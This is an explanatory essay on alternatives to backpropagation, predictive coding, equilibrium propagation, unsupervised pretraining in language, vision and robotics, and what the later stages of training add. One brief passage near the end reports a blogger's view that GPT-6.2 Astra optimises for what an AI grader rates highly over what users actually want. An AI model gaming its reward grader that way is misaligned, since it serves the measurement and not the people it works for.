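Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex. In the model that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, later areas predict the activity of earlier ones, and the earlier areas pass on only what the prediction missed. In Imbue's interview *Yujia Huang, Caltech*, Huang, a doctoral student who builds networks inspired by this idea, describes the puzzle it was meant to solve. When researchers showed monkeys a longer bar, some visual cells responded less, though one might expect a bigger stimulus to produce a bigger response. This makes sense if the cells signal prediction errors, because the rest of a long bar is easy to predict.

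As a way of training image classifiers, predictive coding usually runs in the opposite direction, with predictions going from input to output and errors coming back. Every unit has a value and an error, which is the difference between its value and what the layer before predicts. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors. For the chain this is

E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²

Training proceeds in three steps:

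1. Fix the input at 1 and the output at its target, 0.
2. Let the hidden unit settle where the energy is lowest. At h = 0.5 the whole error is at the output. Lowering h reduces that error but creates one at the hidden unit, and the best compromise is h = 0.1. The errors are then −0.4 at the hidden unit and −0.2 at the output.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the error at its far end times the activity at its near end. That gives −0.4 for w₁ and −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 for w₂, both multiplied by the step size.

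Backpropagation would have given −2 for w₁ and −0.5 for w₂. The signs agree, but w₁ changes 20 times as much as w₂ instead of four times. The match is closer when the errors are small.

Every weight change now uses only local quantities, and the errors reach the hidden layers without a separate backward pass. Weight transport is still a problem because the hidden unit has to multiply the output's error by w₂ while it settles. This is easier to arrange than in backpropagation if the forward and return connections join the same two cells, since a local rule could then keep their weights equal.

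Depth causes more trouble in practice. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) puts the limit at roughly seven layers. Beyond that, the energy stays concentrated near the output and the early layers get almost no signal. For example, if each layer passed on half of the error, less than 1% would be left after seven layers.

Their remedy is to join the ends of a short network into a loop. For example, if a single unit starts at 0 and repeatedly halves its activity and adds an input of 1, its activity goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Each trip round the loop is equivalent to adding another layer with the same weights, so the network can compute for longer without sending errors through more layers. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that the loop always settles to a single answer if each of its stages shrinks differences, as halving does.

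In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) keep the layers and let each one accumulate its past errors, which strengthens the signal. Their networks match backpropagation with up to 128 layers, although Salvatori and Forasassi note that the networks were tested on tasks about as hard as recognising handwritten digits.

### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017 for any system that settles into a state of low energy, which could be a simulated network or an electrical circuit. In the free phase, the system gets an input and settles. In the nudged phase, a weak force of strength β pulls the output towards the target, and the system settles again. If C is the loss, the slope for any weight w is approximately

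∂C/∂w ≈ [∂E/∂w (nudged) − ∂E/∂w (free)] / β

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) applies this to the predictive coding energy, which can also be used for the chain. In the free phase, the chain settles at h = 0.5 and y = 1 with no errors. A nudge toward the target with β = 0.01 moves the output to 0.952 and the hidden unit to 0.481. The formula then gives estimated slopes of 1.90 for w₁ and 0.46 for w₂, close to the true values of 2 and 0.5. A nudge of the same size away from the target gives 2.11 and 0.55, and averaging the two sets of estimates gives 2.005 and 0.503. The estimates become exact as β approaches zero.

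The feedback in equilibrium propagation is a small displacement of the network's activity, which *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes as encoding the error. The network needs no special machinery to calculate slopes, because settling does the calculation. It also doesn't have to store a history of its activity, even if it has loops, because it compares only settled states.

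The system generally still needs separate phases, because it has to store one settled state while it reaches another. Predictive coding networks can avoid comparing the two states, because all their errors are zero in the free state. The basic method also assumes that the input stays constant while the system settles, so it suits a photograph better than a conversation. Researchers have extended the theory to systems that change over time, but Kerjan and colleagues describe earlier practical uses of equilibrium propagation as small.

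### Forward-forward

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, does without backward signals between layers. Each layer learns to tell real data from false data by a score called goodness, which in the original version is the sum of its squared activities. If a layer has two units with activities 2 and 1, its goodness is 5. Training raises the goodness for real data above a threshold θ and lowers it below θ for false data, using the loss

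L = −log σ(G_real − θ) − log σ(θ − G_false)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. With θ = 4, a goodness of 5 gives a 73% probability that the data are real, and a goodness of 2 gives 12%.

To train a classifier, engineers can write a label into the input. A photograph of a dog with the code for "dog" counts as real, and the same photograph with the code for "teapot" counts as false. The network makes one forward pass with each, which gives the algorithm its name. Layers usually rescale their activity before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could copy the goodness without learning anything new.

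Forward-forward does not approximate backpropagation. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes it as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. In the two-weight chain, w₁ would change to improve the goodness of the hidden unit, regardless of how w₂ then affected the output. The layer-by-layer training of 2006 had the same weakness.

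*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) traces the poor results of deep forward-forward networks to two problems. First, all the layers learn at once, so each has to fit inputs that the layer below keeps changing. Second, the deeper layers come to represent different pictures in increasingly similar ways, which leaves them little to learn from. The paper's proof of the first problem gives only an upper limit on the damage, but in the experiments the loss did fall quickly and then level off.

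### How close the methods come to backpropagation

Researchers have recently tested all these approaches on harder problems. The table compares their scores with those of backpropagation on the same network. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of ten.

| Method | Task | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback sent directly from the output (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 27.2% | 68.0% |
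| Predictive coding trained by equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | ImageNet, 10 layers | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Forward-forward (Gong and colleagues) | ImageNet, 8 layers | 23.0% | 46.2% |
| Backpropagation only within blocks of layers (Yin and colleagues) | Six language tests, 2 billion weights | 45.8% | 46.1% |

The random feedback result comes from Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. They explain that the right way to send an error back depends on the current activity of the later layers. Backpropagation sends nothing through a unit that is silent for a particular picture, whereas a fixed random connection sends the same signal whether or not the unit is active. They therefore give each hidden layer a small network that learns to imitate the layers above it, which raises the score from 27.2% to 55.4%.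 Another option is to give the return connections the same signs as the forward ones but not the same strengths. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports that this approaches backpropagation's performance on ImageNet, so a brain may need only a rough match between the two sets of connections.

Kerjan and colleagues have the strongest result for a method without a backward pass. It is the first ImageNet result for either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation. Their network's top five guesses missed the correct category for 13.2% of the pictures, compared with 15.3% for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

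Predictive coding has made less progress with language so far. Salvatori and Forasassi trained a looped model with 8.7 million weights on 48 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 13.0 on simple children's stories and 110.8 on Wikipedia text. The same model scored slightly worse, 13.3 and 112.6, when the researchers calculated the slopes directly, which is good evidence for the learning rule at this size. But they did not compare the model with an ordinary language model made of many separate layers, so the looped design might still be much worse.

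Forward-forward has improved quickly from a weak start. Hinton's original version reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) raised that to 90.6% by measuring goodness separately in different parts of the picture. It also reached 51.6% on ImageNet with a much wider network than the one in the table.

Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, tested how much of the remaining gap comes from the method itself. A forward-forward network was less accurate than a matching network trained by backpropagation, by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100. But it was 2 points more accurate on artificial data with 50 categories, so success on artificial tasks is a poor guide to success on real images. Chen's network scored 49.4% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, but *Covariance-Aware Goodness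 for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 71.6% on that subset, so it is risky to treat any one score as the method's limit.

The language result in the table comes from *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which cuts a 24-layer language model into two or four blocks. Backpropagation works within each block, but no error crosses between blocks. Each block learns to predict the next token for itself, using a copy of the final layer's weights from the previous step. The largest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.6 with two blocks and 22.2 with four, compared with 20.9 for backpropagation throughout. A large model can therefore learn well without sending errors through all its layers. However, errors still travel through the six or twelve layers of each block, so learning is much less local than it would be if each synapse responded only to the two cells it connects.

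Most of these tests used labels because labels make it easy to compare ways of assigning credit. The language models are exceptions, since they predict hidden text. Some local methods also learn from pictures without labels. Chen cites a forward-forward variant that makes its own false examples and a network that uses a version of Hebb's rule. Each reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after researchers added a simple classifier trained with labels.

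### Feedback while perceiving

Kerjan and colleagues' network uses feedback connections only to learn. Once trained, it classifies a photograph in a single forward pass. Engineers can also use ordinary backpropagation to train a network that uses feedback connections while it processes a photograph.

Huang's networks use feedback in this second way. Given a blurry picture, the network makes a first guess, such as "cat", generates what a cat should look like and compares that with the input. If they don't match, it revises the guess. In experiments, this made the networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture. The interviewer, Kanjun Qiu, gives an example from human hearing. In a talk by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Qiu heard a distorted recording of a sentence as noise. After hearing the sentence spoken clearly, Qiu could make it out in the same recording. The difference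 must have come from what Qiu now expected to hear.

Salvatori and Forasassi's circular network uses feedback both to learn and to find its answers. In tests on Sudoku, puzzles that needed longer chains of deduction took more trips round the loop. A second version also received its own previous answer as an input. It had a tenth as many weights but solved 85.7% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 68.2% for the original. Part of the gain may come from its training, which corrected it after every round.

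Language models do something similar when they process their own output. A typical model processes the text so far in one pass from the first layer to the last, chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The network itself is feedforward, because nothing flows from later layers to earlier ones within a pass. But the last layer's activity affects the first layer in later passes through the tokens produced, so the running system counts as a feedback network in the sense that its outputs affect what it does next. For example, a model that writes "17 × 6 = 92" can then process that line, detect the mistake and write a correction.

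However, the loop carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while the layer that produced it may hold 2,048 numbers. The model's weights also do not change when it reads its own text. The loop affects what the model learns only if engineers train the model on its own output, for example by rewarding correct answers.

One reader of *Brains and backprop* expected little progress towards general AI until recurrent networks, which have internal loops, succeed at unsupervised learning, because these networks are the closest match to a brain. That is a reasonable guess about how brains work, but general AI may not need loops inside the network if a feedforward network can get a loop by taking its earlier output as input.

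### What the brain's learning rule implies for forecasts

The main argument of *Brains and backprop* is that the way brains learn is evidence about how soon general AI will arrive. People still outperformed machines at many tasks in 2018. Either AI was missing some fundamental idea, which the essay calls a "secret sauce", or it needed only better engineering and more computing power. The essay distinguishes four possibilities:

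- Cells cannot do backpropagation at all. Its absence from brains then shows little about how good it is.
- Cells could do it, but evolution had no realistic way to get there, just as no animal has evolved wheels on axles. Again, little follows.
- Evolution could have produced it but settled on something else. There is then probably a better method, and general AI is further off.
- Brains do use it. Evolution and engineers have then found the same solution, a missing idea is less likely, and general AI is closer.

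Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an idea is missing. They also think there is a 50% chance that brains use something like backpropagation if no idea is missing, and a 20% chance if one is. Discovering that brains use it should lower their probability of a missing idea to 29%, and discovering that brains don't should raise it to 62%.

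The argument's weak point is the assumption that evolution would have used backpropagation if it were the best method within reach. Backpropagation may be better than what evolution found, which the essay accepts for cases where evolution could not have produced it. If the difficulty of evolving backpropagation reduces the 50% to 25%, failing to find it in brains raises the probability of a missing idea to only 52%.

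The best learning method may also depend on how much data the learner has for each connection. By Rocki's figures, a person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of life, whereas Yin and colleagues trained 2 billion weights on 15 billion tokens, or about 7.5 tokens for each weight.

Several readers replied that the essay asked the wrong question. Backpropagation is one way to calculate the slope of the loss, and a system with many independent parts might have better ways. In their view, the important question is whether brains follow the slope at all. The result from the chain supports this view, since equilibrium propagation needed no backward pass to find nearly the same slopes as backpropagation. Neuroscientists could therefore rule out backpropagation in the brain and still find that brains learn in essentially the same way as today's networks.

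Another reader took the proofs that predictive coding approximates backpropagation as support for the idea that brains do something similar. Those proofs and the newer experiments make it more plausible that cells could work this way, without showing that they do. Matteucci and colleagues found no evidence of such a mechanism in the sensory cortex, although it may well be hard to detect.

Even a clear answer would settle less than the essay suggests, because the learning rule is only one part of a learner. When Kerjan and colleagues trained a small network on downsized ImageNet images, switching between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation changed the error rate for the top five guesses by about 0.1 percentage points. Changing the loss function lowered that rate from about 56% to 37%. If brains do use backpropagation, engineers would still have to find out what errors brains reduce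 and what structure they start with, and a missing idea could lie in either.

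## What pretraining on unlabelled data has achieved

In 2015 Sutskever said that nobody had yet passed his test for unsupervised learning, which was whether learning from unlabelled data first would help a system with a labelled task later. In 2018 he co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-1, a language model that passed the test comfortably. Engineers now call this initial learning pretraining, and today's leading language models all go through it. The claim that engineers have no good method therefore needs checking again, separately for language, vision and action, because the answer differs between them.

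### From a sentence to a change in the weights

Suppose a training text contains the words "the dog buried its nose". A language model learns from them in five steps:

1. A program splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers are weights too, so training can change them.
2. The lists pass through the layers of the network. In a transformer, the usual design, every position can draw on the positions before it, so the numbers at "its" come to reflect the dog and the burying. A mask blocks the later positions, because otherwise the network could simply copy the answer.
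3. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).
4. The loss is −ln p for the token that actually came next.
5. Backpropagation works out the slope of the loss for every weight, and each weight takes a small step downhill.

Suppose the only candidates for the next word are "bone", "nose" and "car", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. The next word is "nose", so the loss is 1.41. The slope of the loss for each score is the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for "nose" and 0 for the others, so the slopes are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. If a single unit with an activity of 2 feeds all three scores and the step size is 0.1, its weight to "nose" rises by 0.15, and its weights to "bone" and "car" fall by 0.13 and 0.02. The next time the same words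 come up, "nose" will have a probability of 36%.

Real steps are much smaller, and each one averages over a large batch of text. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 predictions in one pass through the network, and nobody has to label any of them.

The next token often depends on geography or arithmetic, even though the loss has no explicit term for either. Predicting the word after "the capital of Peru is" takes geography, and predicting the number after "17 × 6 =" takes multiplication. When an English sentence follows its French original, a model that can translate will predict it better than one that can't. The model learns simple regularities first, such as the fact that some number follows an equals sign. Once it has learned those, it can reduce the loss further only by learning harder ones. The predictor of "dog" and "cat" texts did this on a small scale, gaining most from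 spelling and only then from the rule that the words alternate.

Text also suits this method better than pictures do. In the model of CIFAR-10 photographs, more than half of the bits described errors too small to see. Text usually omits such fine detail, as when a writer mentions a lawn without giving the position of every blade of grass. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, add that language consists of discrete symbols, which makes prediction tasks easy to set up. A network can give each of 50,000 tokens a probability, but it cannot list every possible next frame of a video.

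### GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI pretrained GPT-1, a model with 117 million weights, on about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it on labelled examples of each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. Without the pretraining, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8 million web pages. It could attempt some tasks without any labelled examples. For example, the researchers prompted it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, because a summary often follows those letters on the web.

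GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. When the input gave three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation was the fourth word's translation. Pretraining on unlabelled text had greatly reduced the number of labelled examples it needed, much as a child who has watched animals for years can learn the word "spaniel" from one or two examples.

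The training objective was the same for all three models. The main difference was scale.

### What more computing power buys

Researchers describe the benefits of scale with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training it. The standard form is

L(C) = E + A·C^α

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, E is a floor that no amount of computing gets below, and α is negative. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, recount that researchers established such laws for language models in 2020 and 2022, and also for images and video. The laws are useful because engineers can fit them to small models and then forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

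Zholus and colleagues looked for a similar law in models that predict what a robot's cameras will show after it moves. For one set of recordings from a real robot, the standard form fits with E = 0.182, A = 108.8 and α = −0.151. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the part of the error above the floor, E, by about 0.71. The predicted error falls from 0.286 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.255 at 10²¹ and 0.234 at 10²², so each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by less than the one before.

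A second formula, L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), lets the exponent change with the amount of computing. Zholus and colleagues fitted both formulas to models with up to 2 billion weights and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The second formula was off by 0.0006 on these recordings and the standard one by 0.002. Both fit the small models well, but the second has a higher floor, 0.218, which implies that the largest models were already close to the best this method could do with these data.

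What a model can do may also change suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. In a simulated kitchen, models learned to move a robot's arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ training operations. Getting the arm around an obstacle took about 10²¹. No model pushed an object towards a target until about 10²², although the loss had been falling all along.

Scale alone was not enough either. At first, smaller models often beat larger ones at avoiding the obstacle. In training, the models had predicted only two steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, but the task required them to look further ahead. When the researchers extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, larger models did better, as expected. From the first results alone, more computing power would have seemed of little use for such tasks.

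### Learning to see without labels

Contrastive learning, which compares related pictures with unrelated ones, can use the softmax formula too. The network gets two crops of one photograph along with many other photographs, and has to pick out the matching crop. If s is the similarity between two representations and τ is a constant, the loss is

L = −ln [ e^(s_match/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

where the sum covers the match and all the others. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 to the match and 0.2 to each of 99 other pictures, the network gives the match a probability of 80%. With 9,999 others it gives the match only 4%, so it has to make finer distinctions to keep the loss low.

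Masked prediction hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Early versions predicted the missing pixels, while later ones predict a representation of the hidden part.

Self-distillation uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. DINOv3 takes two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. The student might receive a crop showing only a dog's ear and some grass, and it is trained to match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the dog. The teacher starts untrained, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, for example 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the student's current one. The two copies could match by producing the same output for every picture, so the training also spreads the pictures across a large set of learned categories and pushes their representations apart.

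DINOv3 has 6.7 billion weights and learned mainly from 1.7 billion images, which the researchers selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. To test it, they froze the network and used labels only to train one final layer. For ImageNet's thousand categories, that layer has about 4 million weights, less than a thousandth of the total. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

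| Network | How it learned | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (hard pictures) | ObjectNet (hard pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5 | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

ViT-22B is about three times as large as DINOv3 and learned from three to four billion labelled pictures, yet it does only slightly better on ordinary photographs and worse on the hard ones. The comparison is rough, because ViT-22B's testers used a slightly different procedure.

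DINOv3 does best at tasks that depend on where things are. In marking which part of a picture belongs to which object, it averaged 55.9% overlap with the correct answer, compared with 42.7% for SigLIP 2, a network trained on captions. Its typical error in estimating indoor distances was 37% smaller than SigLIP 2's. This is probably because a caption such as "a dog on a lawn" does not specify where the dog ends and the lawn begins.

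The objective still did not match what the researchers wanted. After about 200,000 training steps, the network kept getting better at classifying whole pictures but worse at marking out objects. To correct this, they compared the similarities between image patches with those in an earlier copy of the network, and penalised any differences. They could detect the fault only because they had labelled tests of both abilities.

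### From video to robots

A video adds motion, which is where the girl's expectation about the dog behind the sofa comes from. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a family of models that learn only by predicting representations of hidden parts of videos. Its successor, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its loss is

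L = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

where x is the video with patches missing and y is the complete video. E is the encoder, P predicts the representation of the missing patches, and Ē is a slowly moving average of the encoder. Training does not adjust Ē to make its output easier to predict. A constant output would still give a loss of zero, but this arrangement prevents collapse in practice.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on short clips in which the motion matters, and it identified 77.3% of the actions. DINOv2, which learned from still pictures, identified 50.7%. They also scored the model on whether its five best guesses included the action that began a second later in cooking videos. It scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

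Performance depends heavily on the details of the objective, as a later version shows. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss had covered only the hidden patches, so training did not reward the model for keeping local information about the visible ones. Extending the loss to visible patches raised the score for marking out objects from 22.2 to 33.8, but lowered action recognition from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several layers brought action recognition back to 72.1%. With more data, a larger model and higher-resolution images, the scores reached 47.9 for marking out objects and 77.7% for action recognition.

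Researchers still disagree about the best training target. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a teacher model to predict pixels, then freeze it and train a student model to predict the teacher's representations. This gave the best results so far on several video tests, so predicting pixels can be a useful first step even though it is a poor final objective for recognition. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of models that predict how the world changes, cites evidence that training on prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes a video model's representations useful for choosing actions.

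To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2 and trained a second network on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's movements, but no rewards and no information about which attempts had succeeded. Given the current view and a possible movement, this network predicts the representation of the next view. The robot then works as follows:

1. A person provides a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper.
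2. The system tries out 800 possible movements in the model and keeps the ones that bring the predicted view closest to the goal.
3. It tries 800 more like those, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan. A rival model that generates video took 4 minutes, although it tried only a tenth as many movements.

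The next table compares robots that plan in this way with robots that learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. The first four rows come from Assran and colleagues, who compared their system with Octo. The last three come from Zholus and colleagues, who compared their largest model with two newer systems, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅.

| Task on a real robot arm | Planning with a video model | Imitation |
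|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it, with three goal pictures | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it, with three goal pictures | 65% | 10% |
| Grasp an object, with one goal picture | 67% | 22% and 5% |
| Lift an object, with one goal picture | 50% | 12% and 0% |
| Pick up an object and place it, with one goal picture | 27% | 40% and 53% |

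It is impressive that a model with 62 hours of robot data beat Octo, which had learned from more than a million recorded robot movements. The arms were also in two laboratories absent from the training data. But each success rate in the first four rows comes from only 20 attempts, and the researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

The goal pictures also affect the results. For the 80% result, people supplied pictures of the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place, which broke the task into stages for the robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the newer and larger model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a similar task. The two studies used different objects and settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the extra pictures help. The imitation systems in the last three rows followed written instructions instead of pictures,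 and Zholus and colleagues suspect that the systems failed at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in their training data.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Language models now do far more than fill in words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include work on two of the most famous problems in mathematics: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

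The same models still make mistakes that hardly any adult would. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Much of that drop is to be expected, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The inconsistency would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on the answers.

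Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. The exam's questions were chosen to make a failure surprising, so the figure shows where the remaining elementary mistakes are concentrated, not how often vision fails in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. Both results may soon be outdated. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam within six months.

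Models also score higher than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions such as which of two objects is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the scores were 71.3% and 85.6%. These comparisons are approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In simulated scenes, however, people beat all the base models.

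It is hard to say how much of this reflects unsupervised learning, because companies publish little about how they train the visual parts of their best models. A network that learned from captions may also miss details for the reason DINOv3's results suggest, so some of the failures could come from relying too much on labels.

### Whether human text is hidden supervision

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that language models learn without supervision. A child has to find the dog in the light that reaches her eyes, while a language model gets the word "dog" from people who have already found the dog, named it and decided that it was worth mentioning. Some of the text, such as quizzes with printed answers, dictionaries and books in two languages, is labelled in the strictest sense. A model that learns to predict the answers in a quiz is doing supervised learning with labels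 that somebody wrote for another purpose.

This is a fair description of the data, but it weakens the case for unsupervised learning less than it seems to. The original worry was how much labour it would take to label the world. If a large share of the labels already exists in books and on websites, engineers do not have to label the things people have written about. Children also benefit from other people's thinking, though language models get far more of this help than any child.

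Predicting human text can be harder than writing it. This answers the related objection that a model trained to predict text can never do better than the people who wrote it. For example, someone can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them in a moment, and write down the product followed by the factors. A model that reads the product first has to predict the factors, which is much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2023. It shows only that the training objective rewards abilities beyond the writer's, and a model may fail to acquire them. But the verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that systems first trained on human text can help produce results beyond what people had written.

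As the objection says, success with text is weak evidence that the same methods could form concepts from raw experience. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 are better tests because they learned from pictures and videos without any words. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and after further training the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on several tests. Researchers had commonly assumed that a visual network needs to learn from captions for this to work. Some of the video model's representations evidently correspond well to the things people have words for.

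People have still influenced these data by photographing what interested them and by choosing which pictures to use. Siméoni and colleagues used shorter training runs to measure the effect of selecting pictures. The network classified 84.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly when trained on random pictures from their collection, and 87.2% when trained on their final selection. Its accuracy at identifying species of animals and plants rose from 70.1% to 87.0%.

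An automatic method achieved most of the improvement on species, reaching 81.3% without people picking suitable pictures. It groups similar pictures and then draws evenly from the groups. It used an earlier network, DINOv2, to judge similarity, and DINOv2 had itself learned from a selected collection. Even so, a learner that can sort its own experience and pay more attention to the rare parts seems to need much less human help than the final figures suggest. Selection had only a small effect for video, where choosing clips that resembled standard test collections raised V-JEPA 2's average score by 1.4 percentage points.

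### What the later stages of training add

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If someone types a question, it may continue with a second question, as if the text were an exam paper. Companies therefore train it further. People write good answers for the model to imitate, which is supervised learning. People also compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and give the reward instead.

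OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that adding the first two of these stages to GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing used for its pretraining. Yet people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights that had gone through both stages to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small amount of supervision therefore made the model much more useful. It probably did so by teaching the model to use what it had already learned in the way people wanted, rather than by teaching it more facts than GPT-3 had learned.

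Rewards for correct answers can have an even larger effect. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it using only such rewards, without human-written solutions. Its accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards adds new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared several pretrained models with versions trained further with rewards, letting each model attempt the same problems many times. The models trained with rewards did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the pretrained models solved more of the problems. This suggests that the rewards mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Raising the 5% to 90% makes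 the model far more useful, but it could already find the solution before.

But the distinction matters less for long problems. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will complete the proof in about 36% of its attempts, which is in practice a new ability. The 2025 result also came from models with much less of this training than a company could now afford, so it may not hold for the systems that produce new mathematics today.

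Training with rewards has drawbacks too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Mowshowitz thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one critic's judgement, but it is what one would expect, since training with rewards improves whatever the grader measures.

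LeCun's cake analogy is a reasonable description of how these models learn. They learn most of what they know by predicting unlabelled data, and a small amount of training with labels and rewards then has a disproportionate effect on their behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the cherry on the cake, has contributed more than the analogy implied, at least in mathematics.

### Language, vision and action

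The premise that engineers lack a good method is no longer true for language. They may lack a method good enough for general AI, and Byrnes expects language models to stall before reaching it. But that is a different claim, which the four-step argument does not support.

The premise is mostly false for vision as well. Networks trained without labels now recognise objects about as well as networks trained with labels, and are better at locating them. Engineers still lack a visual system that gets easy questions right every time, but it is unclear whether unsupervised learning is the cause.

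The premise holds up best for action. A robot that places an object correctly in 27% of its attempts is much less capable than a child who can clear a table, and imitation did better at that task. Part of the reason is a shortage of recorded actions. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections from 12 kinds of robot and got 6,692 hours of them, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. People have been writing for centuries and filming for decades, but they have hardly ever recorded the movements and forces of their hands.

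## Where machines still learn less efficiently than people

The shortage of robot recordings would matter less if a robot could learn as much from an hour of practice as a person does. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. One learner is ten times as sample-efficient as another if it needs a tenth as much data to get its error down to the same level. People often forget to use the same level of error when they compare children with language models, and without it the comparison doesn't make sense.

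### Counting words, hours and bytes

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Companies rarely publish figures for their best models, but Alibaba pretrained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

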